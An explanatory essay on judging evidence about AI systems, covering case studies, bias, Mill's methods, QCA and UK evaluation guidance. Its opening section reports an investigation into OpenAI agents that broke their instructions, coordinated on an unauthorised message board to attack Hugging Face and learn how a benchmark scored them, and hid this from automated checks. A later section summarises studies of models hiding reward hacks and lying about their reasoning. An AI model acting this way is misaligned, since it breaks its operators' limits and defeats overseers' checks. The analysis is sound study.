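The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions. All the answers are preliminary, but some claim much more than others.

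| Question | Answer | Kind of claim | How firmly the investigators word it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An unreleased research model (about 95 per cent of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5 per cent) | Descriptive | Firmly, though other models may have played a small part |
| What were their instructions? | To solve hacking tasks by the intended route only | Descriptive | Firmly |
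| What happened, and in what order? | A timeline from 26 June to 13 July | Mostly descriptive | Firmly for the main events, but they don't know why many agents stopped at once on 12 July |
| What was the agents' reasoning? | Most wanted to learn how the benchmark scored them | Causal, as an account of motive | The attack "seemed primarily motivated" by this |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | Descriptive about attempts, causal about aims | Cautiously, because the searches may have missed stronger examples |
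| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on a large scale | Descriptive | Firmly, adding that single agents "likely" could not have achieved some of the results |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, partly because some tasks were impossible | Causal | Mostly as plain fact |

The claim about motive rests partly on a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An analysing agent labelled the reasons each had expressed, allowing several per agent, and found an interest in the scoring system in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring system for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators say they had no time to check the labels carefully and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

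The agents' behaviour is better evidence. They had already found a way to work out the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. An agent that already has the answer gains little by stealing it, but it could still have a reason to find out how the scorer works. However, nearly all the agents in the incident were copies of one model and had read the same message board, so the behaviour of the 97 agents doesn't count as 97 independent pieces of evidence.

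The scorer's supposed check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so one possible experiment is to tell the agents truthfully how the scoring works and see whether they still attack. The investigators could not try this on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

### Did the impossible tasks cause the cheating?

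The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into by the intended route. Wijk and colleagues write that an impossible task "drives agents to explore widely for ways to cheat", and that this led the agents to the message board. This explanation is plausible and fits what many agents wrote. But of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, the investigators studied only ones that had used the board.

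*Selecting on the outcome* means studying only the cases in which something happened. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and 7,000 of them had impossible tasks. The table shows two possibilities for the 1,200 agents that used the board. All the numbers except the 1,200 are invented.

| Board users with impossible tasks | Share of agents with impossible tasks that used the board | Share of agents with solvable tasks that used the board |
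|---|---|---|
| 420 of 1,200 | 6 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 900 of 1,200 | 12.9 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

In the first row, agents with impossible tasks are just as likely to use the board as other agents, even though 420 transcripts would show an agent with an impossible task looking for a way to cheat. In the second row, agents with impossible tasks are more than five times as likely to use the board. The investigators say the agents that started looking for a way to cheat "usually" had impossible tasks, which suggests something closer to the second row, but they give no rates.

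The remedy is to sample ordinary cases too, in this example agents that never used the board. The same applies to METR's list, reported by The Decoder, of 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The list can show what kinds of failure occur, but without the uneventful runs it can't show which conditions make failure more likely. Even with ordinary cases in the sample, impossible tasks might differ from solvable ones in other ways, such as the type of software involved.

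There were other possible causes. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Another noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations. The models therefore began using such boards before the July test, though the benchmark may still have been necessary for the attack. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

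### Who controlled the evidence

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and asked for the question about the benchmark to be added. Questions about training, OpenAI's safeguards and its own response were excluded. These terms do not make the answers wrong, but they led the investigators to examine the benchmark as a possible cause without examining training, a major alternative. A reader could easily conclude that the benchmark mattered more than training, although nobody had compared the two.

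OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it.

The Indian Express objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms and that the report may have been incomplete. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) similarly criticized the assessments OpenAI announced in November, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what was examined.

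The investigators described OpenAI as forthcoming because it invited them back twice and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their findings were unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it less likely that the company dictated them, but readers can't check how much that worry softened the wording.

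The terms of access also affect interviews. The nine OpenAI researchers explained how the company had assembled the data, which outsiders could not have worked out alone. They also agreed with the investigators that agents rarely tried to deceive people, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both groups studied records of the same agents.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo Research, one of the assessors, may speak to for the November assessments. The terms reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours, but it could hide an accurate account that only one employee can give. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

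### When people judge AI's effect on their own work

Interviewees can be wrong about causes even when they are honest and their employer isn't present. A handler who says that the assistant saves an hour a day has to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it.

METR compared developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed with the measured effect in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 trial by Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein. Sixteen experienced developers provided 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

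A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers, who had just done the work themselves, thought it had taken 80. The slowdown was measured in sixteen people using the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current tools. The developers' error is a better reason to distrust self-reports in general, although people may judge other kinds of work more accurately.

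METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described its problems in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent *less* time among developers who had taken part before (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less among new recruits (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

METR did not trust these figures. Some developers had refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If they held back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial would understate its benefit. Suppose AI saves 40 per cent of the time on half of 100 equally long tasks and nothing on the rest, an average saving of 20 per cent. If developers hold back 30 of the tasks on which it helps, 70 remain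 and the average saving is

(20 × 40 + 50 × 0) / 70 = 11.4 per cent.

Randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the trial. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. The time spent on one task was also hard to measure when a developer ran several agents at once. METR thought that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were weak evidence of how much.

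### When a model explains its own answer

A model's stated reasoning can also omit the real cause of its answer. Researchers can test for this by introducing a possible cause. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

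The 2025 Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues) tested whether models mention hints that change their answers, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it on average 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

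Asking a model why it did something may not reveal the cause. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), Walden found that models denied relying on hints even when he asked them about unusual content in the question and his experiments showed that they had used the hints. If the managers ask the call centre's assistant a day later why it promised a refund, it will produce a plausible explanation from the text of the conversation. Re-running the conversation without the line suspected of causing the promise is a better test.

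A model's written reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. A model can use a hint that gives away the answer without working anything out. METR repeated the hint experiments in 2025 with hints that took several steps to use, and reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that the model's reasoning almost always showed that it had used them.

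The attack on Hugging Face took days of planning, which agents could hardly have done without writing it down. The investigators also looked for signs that agents had tried to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. The transcripts are therefore fairly good evidence of what the agents planned, but weaker evidence of why they were so ready to cheat or to help one another. Like the hints, a tendency acquired in training can influence every decision without appearing in the text.

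### Knowing how the story ended

People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them one of several possible endings. Whichever ending they were told, they rated it as more probable than people who were told none did, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

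Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgements of other people's work. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care described in real cases. Each case had two versions, identical except for whether the patient's harm was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed the harm from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings of "appropriate" care fell by 31 percentage points.

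Hindsight could also distort judgments of OpenAI's decisions before the attack. On 4 July 2026, heavy activity by OpenAI's agents caused an outage in an internal system. The company investigated, fixed a weakness, reset the system and approved new tests on 7 July. The outage now looks like an obvious warning, but to judge the decision fairly, reviewers would need to know how often similar outages had turned out to be harmless. They would also need to know how often suspicions like those of the testers who correctly sensed that something was off about GPT-4o had turned out to be wrong before giving those testers credit.

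One remedy is to give reviewers only the records that existed when the decision was made, mixed with records of similar decisions that ended well. They then estimate the risk without knowing the outcome. But it would be hard to find a qualified reviewer who had not heard of the Hugging Face attack, and whoever selects the records already knows which details turned out to matter.

### Looking for what one expects to find

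*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed each of five experts a pair of fingerprints that the same expert had judged to be a match years earlier, but told them the prints came from a famous case of mistaken identity. Four of the five no longer called the prints a match.

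In the Hugging Face investigation, the searches used an AI model to pick out the most relevant examples of a given behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. Such a search will usually find something in over a thousand long transcripts. Examples can show that a behaviour occurred, but not that it was typical or that it explains the attack.

Writing down rival explanations before reading the evidence makes it harder to favour one. For each, investigators record what they would expect to find and what would count against it. If agents mainly wanted solutions, for example, those that already had the answer should have lost interest in the attack. If they mainly wanted to please other agents, many should have joined only after a request. Such lists are rarely complete, and the investigators added a search for falsified records only after finding some.

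*Blind double coding* addresses differences in interpretation. Two people label the same records separately, without seeing each other's labels or, if possible, knowing which explanation the investigators favour. Simple agreement can look impressive by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 agents was interested in the scoring system, and each says yes for 97. Even if they chose those 97 at random, they would agree on about 94 agents, because 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.94. If they agree on 94, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about zero, and their agreement is no evidence that the labels are reliable. Now suppose they instead choose one main motive for each agent, and each coder puts 60 agents in one category, 30 in a second and 10 in a third.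 Chance agreement is then 0.46, so agreeing on 85 agents gives a kappa of 0.72, which most researchers would consider good.

A high kappa shows that coders interpret the records the same way, but they may all be wrong. Two copies of one AI model are especially likely to share a mistake, as the two analysing agents apparently did when they read about the malicious code. A person or a different model as the second coder would provide a better check.

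Evidence from another source can reveal errors that all the coders share. Hugging Face says the agents' access ended on 13 July, and the transcripts support this. Because the company had its own records, that agreement is more convincing than agreement between the transcripts and the message board, which both came from OpenAI. Hugging Face's records cover only its own systems, so they can confirm when the agents lost access but not why they wanted it.

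## What can one case, or a handful, show about other systems?

Any company that runs AI agents has reason to read the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, even if it has never dealt with OpenAI or Hugging Face. Other agencies will want to know whether the results from the invented call centre apply to them. How much they can learn from a single case depends on the kind of claim they want to make.

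### Proving that something can happen

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something is possible. The transcripts show that AI agents used a shared message board to organise a break-in at another company, so a security team can no longer argue, as it could before July 2026, that agents would never do this.

But the incident doesn't show how often agents do this. Suppose the team watches 1,000 independent test runs and sees one break-in. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate is about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so even when the number of runs is known, one event leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of more than 200. News reports of incidents usually don't give the number of runs.

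### Refuting a universal claim

If the call centre's supplier promises that the assistant never offers refunds, one transcript of a refund offer disproves the promise, whereas even a million conversations without such an offer would not prove it. The traditional example is the claim that all swans are white, which one black swan refutes.

A transcript of a refund offer refutes the supplier's promise only if the transcript is genuine and the promise covers the case. The supplier might reply that the agency set up the assistant incorrectly, which is a fair defence if the supplier stated the correct settings beforehand. But if it adds a new exception after every failure, no failure can count against the promise. A single refund offer also does not refute weaker claims, such as "the assistant almost never offers refunds".

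### Testing a precise number

Suppose the supplier claims instead that the assistant fails once in a million independent uses, and it fails within the agency's first ten. If the claim were true, the probability of at least one failure in ten uses would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. Suppose the managers had been 99 per cent sure of the supplier's figure and had given a 1 per cent chance to a rate of 1 in 1,000. The early failure is about 1,000 times as probable under the higher rate, so their confidence in the supplier's figure should fall from 99 to 9 per cent.

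One event can count this heavily only because the supplier's claim was so precise and bold. If the supplier had claimed a failure rate of 1 in 20, the chance of a failure within the first ten uses would have been 40 per cent, and such a failure would be no reason for suspicion.

The calculation tests the claimed failure rate but doesn't identify the cause. It uses only that rate and the number of uses, so the result would be the same whether the failure came from a line in the prompt, a broken server or an error in the refund policy.

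How the managers learned of the failure also matters. If 100,000 customers each use the assistant ten times, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will see a failure even if the supplier's figure is correct. A failure that someone picks out of the news afterwards is therefore much weaker evidence against that figure than a failure in ten uses that the managers had decided in advance to watch.

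Early results from CAR-T therapy, in which doctors alter a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, are an example of learning from a few cases. *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* (Bennett, 2022) describes ten early patients with cancers that were ordinarily fatal. Three had complete remissions, four improved, one improved and then relapsed, and two showed no effect. If we assume that 1 per cent of such patients would have a complete remission without the therapy, three or more remissions would occur by chance in about one in 9,000 groups of ten.

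Doctors also needed evidence of how the therapy worked to attribute the remissions to it. One young patient, Emily Whitehead, became dangerously ill within days, and a chemical signal of inflammation rose to 1,000 times its normal level. Her doctors took this as a sign that the altered cells were destroying the cancer. They gave her a drug that blocked the signal, and she recovered. But ten patients were far too few to show how many the therapy would cure. Three remissions in ten give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 65 per cent for the remission rate.

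### Estimating how common or how large an effect is

A single case rarely supports a claim about how common something is elsewhere, or how large an effect would be. Suppose an AI note-taking tool saves doctors in one hospital 20 minutes a day, and the evaluators have measured this perfectly. Suppose also that its effect varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. If both hospitals are random draws from a normal distribution, the 95 per cent prediction interval for a second hospital is

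20 ± 1.96 × √2 × 15,

which runs from 62 minutes saved to 22 minutes lost. Even this wide range depends on the figure of 15, which has to come from other hospitals.

The case is often not chosen at random. Suppliers publish case studies of their most successful customers. Even if a tool has no effect, the best result among fifty customers will typically be more than two standard deviations above the average. Bennett warns about this problem in research on "best practices", where companies that researchers picked for outstanding results often went on to perform no better than average.

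### Choosing a case that tests a theory

Flyvbjerg nevertheless rejects the rule that nobody can generalise from a single case. He thinks whether they can depends on the case and how the researcher chose it. His main example is Galileo's argument against Aristotle's view that heavier objects fall faster. Two equal weights dropped together fall at the same speed. Aristotle's view implies that they would fall faster if they were stuck together into one heavier object, which seemed absurd to Galileo. After the invention of the air pump, people could drop a piece of lead and a feather in a vacuum and see them fall together. If Galileo's view was right for two such different objects, it was probably right for most others.

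Generalizing from one case works well in physics because one piece of lead falls like any other. Copies of one stored AI model are also very similar, so a prompt that often makes one copy fail should make the others fail about as often in the same conditions. Hospitals differ more from each other, so one hospital's reaction to the model doesn't reliably show how the next will react.

Flyvbjerg also gives an example from sociology. In the 1960s, John Goldthorpe and colleagues tested the idea that well-paid workers in Britain were becoming middle class and losing their working-class identity. They studied Luton, a prosperous industrial town where the idea had the best chance of being true. Even there they found a separate working-class culture, which suggested that the idea was wrong in less prosperous places too.

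Luton was a *most-likely* case for the theory, one where researchers would expect it to hold. Failure in such a case counts heavily against a theory. A theory gains strong support if it succeeds in a *least-likely* case, where researchers would expect it to fail. The political scientist Harry Eckstein called both kinds "crucial cases" in 1975. Bennett's example of a least-likely case is a study of anarchist groups. If even anarchists organise themselves into hierarchies, hierarchy is probably common in other groups.

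Most cases are less informative. Bennett looks at the response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The United States had the money, equipment and central authority to act, and it did, while the World Health Organization lacked all three and did little. Both outcomes were expected, so they gave little reason to widen or narrow the theory. If the United States had failed to act, that would have cast doubt on the theory.

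Researchers can call a case "least likely" only if they already know something about the other cases. Gerring similarly argues that in any case study, researchers need some knowledge of other units to choose one for special attention. Bennett accepts this dependence and treats generalisation as updating what researchers already know.

How strongly a single case can support one theory over another depends heavily on what researchers already know about the case. Suppose one theory predicts that an AI assistant will work in 90 per cent of call centres, while a rival predicts that it will work in 90 per cent of well-run centres but only 10 per cent of badly run ones. The assistant works in a centre that the researchers consider badly run. If they are right about the centre, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favour of the first theory. If there is an even chance that the centre is well run,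 success has a probability of 0.5 under the rival theory, and the ratio falls to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Researchers often have little idea which organisations are difficult for AI systems, so they should be cautious about calling success in a supposedly difficult one a crucial test.

### Generalising through a theory

Robert Yin, who wrote a textbook on case studies, thinks researchers should generalise from a case to a theory rather than to a population. In his definition, which BetterEvaluation's *Analytic Generalization* reproduces, researchers first show how their findings bear on a theory, then use the theory to identify other situations where similar events might occur. Yin advises them to state the theory at the start, look for evidence for rival explanations and, if possible, study more than one case.

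A theory helps because it specifies what the result depends on. Bennett imagines a voter who should have chosen candidate A according to every standard theory, but chose B because B was her sister-in-law. The explanation is convincing, but it applies to very few voters. Darwin's theory of natural selection came from close observation of a few species, but it applies very widely because reproduction and inherited variation are found in all living things. The compiler fault that affected Anthropic's Claude in 2025 is a warning to other companies that use the same compiler in similar ways, but much less so to those that use different software.

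Researchers can use Yin's method to choose which case to study next, but their prediction for that case may be wrong if the theory omits a condition that happened to be present in the original case.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) generalises in this way from one Norwegian children's clinic. The researchers spent 18 months following the developers of an AI system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants and saw each estimate only after deciding on further treatment.

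The developers had assumed that the clinicians would want technical explanations of how the model worked. But when the model estimated the second infant's risk of cerebral palsy at just 1 per cent, a clinician who was slightly worried about that child asked to see what the estimate was based on. The developers then added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of video, so that the clinicians could rewatch the suspicious moments. Later, the model estimated another infant's risk at 76 per cent, while the clinicians thought it was low. They rewatched the video and still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

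Sporsem and colleagues conclude that AI systems need features, which they call *evaluative requirements*, that let users compare the output with their own judgement. In their limitations section, they claim only "theoretical rather than statistical generalization" and ask other researchers to test the idea in other fields. But elsewhere they make the stronger claim that these features are a "necessary class of requirements" for users to see AI systems as trustworthy.

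The case supports the modest version much better. Clinicians in it came to trust a model without a technical explanation, which refutes any claim that users always need one. But the claim that these features are "necessary" covers every such system, and one system that users trusted without them would refute it.

Yin's second step is to ask where else the theory should apply. The clinicians could already assess the videos themselves, had time to watch them again and were responsible for the final decision. Radiologists often work under similar conditions. Sporsem and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists checked an AI system's findings in much the same way. A new call handler who doesn't know the refund policy has no judgement of their own to compare with the assistant's, so the theory may not apply at the call centre.

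A rival explanation is that the clinicians may have been more willing to trust the model because their own hospital had helped lead the research that produced it. A study at a hospital with no connection to the developers would help to test this.

### Comparing two hospitals

Researchers who have two or more cases often compare them using rules that John Stuart Mill published in 1843. They use his *method of agreement* to look for the only condition that cases with the same outcome share. They use his *method of difference* to look for the only condition that differs between a case with the outcome and a case without it.

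Here are two invented hospitals, North and South, that each introduced an AI note-taking tool and later an AI X-ray reader:

| Condition | Note-taking tool, North | Note-taking tool, South | X-ray reader, North | X-ray reader, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New computers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bonus for using it | No | Yes | No | No |
| Still in use after a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

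Both hospitals still use the note-taking tool, and training is the only condition they share for it, so the method of agreement implies that training is the cause. Only North still uses the X-ray reader, and training is the only listed difference between the hospitals for that tool, so the method of difference also implies that training is the cause.

Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, points out that with so few cases, this reasoning requires four assumptions: causes always produce their effects, there are no measurement errors, the outcome has only one cause, and causes do not interact. He thinks these assumptions are normally unrealistic in social research. The hospital example shows how the reasoning can fail when they do not hold.

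- Chance: if training makes no difference and each hospital has an even chance of keeping the X-ray reader, North will keep it and South will drop it one time in four.
- Measurement error: South's doctors may still use the X-ray reader on computers that the usage logs don't cover.
- Several causes: North may have kept the note-taking tool because of its new computers and South because of the bonus, so training may have had no effect in either.
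- Interactions: training may help only where there are new computers, in which case a hospital with old computers would gain nothing from it.

A condition missing from the table could also explain the result. For example, South's chief radiologist may have disliked the X-ray reader and told staff to ignore it.

Even if training does help, two hospitals provide little evidence of it. Suppose a hospital has a 70 per cent chance of keeping the X-ray reader with training and a 40 per cent chance without it. The pattern in the table, in which only the trained hospital keeps the reader, would then occur 42 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6). If training made no difference and every hospital had an even chance, the same pattern would occur 25 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.7. Even when training helps this much, the opposite pattern would occur 12 per cent of the time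 (0.3 × 0.4) and make training look harmful.

Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, notes that Mill himself ridiculed people who applied such reasoning to the affairs of nations. Mill thought the method of difference was suited mainly to experiments, where a scientist can remove the suspected cause and put it back. Outside experiments, Sekhon recommends comparing how often the outcome occurs with and without the suspected cause.

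He illustrates this with a dispute about revolutions. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign threats contributed to the revolutions in France, Russia and China. The political scientist Barbara Geddes then found seven serious military defeats in Latin America that were not followed by a revolution, two revolutions without a recent defeat, and only one revolution after a defeat. She concluded that the evidence was against Skocpol's argument.

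Geddes' evidence refutes the claims that foreign threats always lead to revolution and that revolutions never happen without them. But Sekhon shows that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that threats make revolution more likely. Revolution followed one of eight defeats (12.5 per cent) and occurred in about 5.5 per cent of 20-year periods without a defeat, by a count that was deliberately unfavourable to Skocpol.

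Sekhon leaves open whether this difference is statistically significant. A rough calculation suggests it isn't. If the periods are independent and defeat makes no difference, at least one of the three revolutions would follow a defeat about 46 per cent of the time. He also warns that weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions, so even a clear difference might not be due to the attacks.

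### What a paired comparison assumes

Seawright (2018) states in *Beyond Mill* that South can show the effect of training in North only if North, without training, would have had the same outcome as South. Regression allows for random differences between cases because they tend to balance out over many cases, but with one case on each side, there are no other cases to balance them out.

Seawright argues that researchers can't know whether the differences between two cases cancel out, or are too small to matter, unless they already know the effects of all those differences. He compares two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard. Koch has been more open about his politics, perhaps because Menard owns a chain of shops that customers could boycott. But the two men also differ in family background, home city and social circle, and someone who thinks those matter has no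 reason to accept the explanation. Even a comparison of identical twins would leave some differences in experience.

A synthetic control has a similar weakness, but analysts can at least check how well it matched the treated organisation before the change, which they cannot do with two hospitals that look alike in a table.

Seawright still thinks researchers should compare cases, but for other purposes. They can first use process tracing to work out what happened within each hospital, then compare hospitals to see whether the same process operates in both and why its results differ. For example, training might lead doctors in both hospitals to start using the X-ray reader, but they might keep using it only where it runs quickly. The comparison would suggest a theory about when training works, which researchers could test elsewhere.

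### Six hospitals and 32 combinations

Comparing every pair of cases quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of cases grows. Charles Ragin's *The Challenge of Small (and Medium) N Research* gives the number of pairs among N cases as N(N − 1)/2, so six hospitals make 15 pairs and thirty make 435. In the 1980s, Ragin developed *qualitative comparative analysis* (QCA), which compares combinations of conditions instead.

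In the simplest form of this method, researchers record each condition as present or absent and list every possible combination in a *truth table*. They then look for combinations that always occur with the outcome. Suppose six hospitals introduce the X-ray reader, and the researchers record five conditions: training, new computers, a bonus, support from the chief radiologist and small size. Five yes-or-no conditions make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so with six hospitals, at least 26 combinations have no case.

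Suppose two large hospitals have training and the chief's support but no bonus, and both keep the reader. Only one has new computers. An analyst using QCA would conclude that computers make no difference in this combination and drop them from the description, leaving "training, the chief's support, no bonus and a large hospital".

Eight of the 32 combinations include both training and the chief's support, and the researchers have seen only two of those eight. They can draw the shorter conclusion, that training and the chief's support are enough, only if they assume that hospitals with any of the other six combinations would also have kept the reader.

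With so few cases, a perfect fit can also easily happen by chance. If we chose the conditions and outcomes for all six hospitals by tossing a coin, about 79 per cent of the time no two hospitals would have the same conditions but different outcomes. QCA could then produce a rule that fits all six perfectly even though the data are random, which is the same problem as overfitting in regression.

Defenders of QCA reply that the missing combinations are a fact about the world, and that every method has to deal with them. A regression with five explanatory variables and six hospitals has no degrees of freedom left (6 − 5 − 1 = 0). It also relies on the assumption that the effects add up in the missing combinations, often without anyone noticing. A truth table shows which combinations are missing, and researchers can state what they assume about each one. Some combinations may also be impossible,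 or too rare to matter. Bennett recommends combining a similar kind of table with process tracing within each case.

These replies support using QCA to organise what researchers know about each hospital. They give less support to its conclusions about combinations that nobody has seen, because those conclusions depend on assumptions that could be false even when researchers state them. The table is still useful for choosing the next case. A small hospital with training and the chief's support would test one of the six assumptions, while another large hospital like the first two would test none.

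## How should an evaluation of one system or organisation be planned and reported?

The managers of the invented call centre made four changes in the same month and only then asked what had reduced complaints. If they had planned the evaluation first, they could have introduced the assistant separately. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, advises officials on this kind of planning in its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024).

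HM Treasury tells evaluators to look first for a way to run an experiment. This is often easier with AI than with a new road, because the agency controls who can use the system and when. It can randomise who gets access, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use a system that is open to everyone. If an experiment isn't possible, evaluators can try a *quasi-experiment*, which compares groups that were not formed at random, such as offices that received the system early and late.

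The remaining option is *theory-based evaluation*. Evaluators write a *theory of change*, an account of how the AI system is supposed to produce its results, and test it against several kinds of evidence, usually without estimating the size of the effect. HM Treasury suggests this approach when AI is introduced into a complex system or alongside other changes, when its outcomes are hard to predict, or when the question is how and for whom it works. Evaluators can also combine it with an experiment, since an experiment alone may show that an assistant helps but not why.

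The call centre introduced its assistant alongside other changes, but the managers can still randomise its use from now on. If they want to know how much it reduces complaints, a randomised trial is therefore a better choice than a theory-based study.

### The 2026 edition of the Magenta Book

The AI guidance supplements HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the government's main guide to evaluation. The May 2026 edition is the first since 2020. HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) lists six areas of substantial change: value for money, testing and adapting policies as they develop, managing benefits, transparency, AI, and programmes for particular places.

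None of these affects the order of choice for evaluating AI. The new material on AI covers evaluators' use of it in their own work. Evaluators are expected to disclose this use and to keep people responsible for interpreting the findings. The 2024 guidance still appears beside the new edition on the government's website.

The AI guidance starts with experiments and asks evaluators to rule them out, whereas HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* starts with the evaluation question and the nature of the programme. The *Magenta Book* states that no single approach suits every programme. An experiment is more feasible if the programme is stable and separate from others, its effect is large and quick, and there are data on individual participants and a comparison group. The call centre has monthly totals, no comparison group and four changes that began together, so these criteria would point the managers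 towards a theory-based study.

But even when a checklist shows that an experiment would be difficult, the alternative may not answer the question. HM Treasury cautions that theory-based methods do not give precise effect sizes, though they can confirm whether a programme had an effect in the desired direction.

According to the *Magenta Book*, when several projects affect one town, the strongest evidence may come from evaluating them together. If the agency only needs to know whether its four changes were worth their total cost, it doesn't have to separate their effects, although it would still need to allow for the season and the new recording rule. Evaluators can also sometimes observe an effect directly. If a project brings water to a village and people then spend less time fetching it, evaluators don't need a comparison village. HM Treasury limits this to cases where nothing else would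 have changed, which excludes the call centre.

### Contribution analysis step by step

*Contribution analysis* is a common form of theory-based evaluation. The evaluator John Mayne introduced it in 1999 as a way to build a "performance story" from figures that organisations already collected. Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, describe how he later turned it into a method for judging cause and effect in complex programmes, where he thought randomised trials were often impractical or inappropriate. They give his steps as follows:

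1. State the question about cause and effect.
2. Develop a theory of change for the programme.
3. Gather the existing evidence for each part of the theory.
4. Assemble the claim that the programme contributed to the result, and assess the challenges to it.
5. Look for more evidence where the claim is weak.
6. Revise the claim, and return to step 4 if necessary.

An earlier version of the second step, which BCcampus reproduces from a 2012 article by Mayne, explicitly includes rival explanations.

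*Contribution analysis*, by TASO, an English research centre for higher education, lists conditions for concluding that a programme contributed to an outcome. The organisation running the programme must have carried out the planned activities, evidence must support the chain of expected results, and the evaluator must have assessed other influences.

"Contributed" has a particular meaning here. According to BetterEvaluation's summary of another of Mayne's papers, a programme makes a difference if it is a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to produce the result. The call centre's assistant and the simpler form would be such a package if the assistant could read only that form.

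Under this definition, a programme can contribute without changing the outcome. Suppose the assistant and the form were enough to bring complaints down to 90, but the new staff would have been enough without them. The assistant would count as contributing because it was a necessary part of one sufficient package, even though complaints would have fallen to 90 without it. Most readers will take "contributed" to mean that complaints would otherwise have been higher, so an evaluator who uses the word should also have evidence of that.

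### The assistant's contribution to fewer complaints

To apply the method, the managers ask whether the assistant contributed to the fall in complaints. Their theory is that handlers use the assistant and therefore give fewer wrong answers, so fewer callers complain. The rival causes are the new staff, the simpler form and the new recording rule.

They deal with the recording rule first because it affects the outcome measure itself. As in the earlier example, clerks apply the new rule to recordings of old calls, and the earlier average drops from 120 to 110. That leaves a fall of 20 to explain. Suppose the managers then collect this evidence:

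| Link | Evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers use the assistant | They open its replies in most calls on topics it covers | Managers told them to, whether or not it helps |
| They give fewer wrong answers | On those topics, 48 of 400 sampled calls contained a wrong answer before and 28 of 400 after | Extra staff gave everyone more time, or the simpler form caused less confusion |
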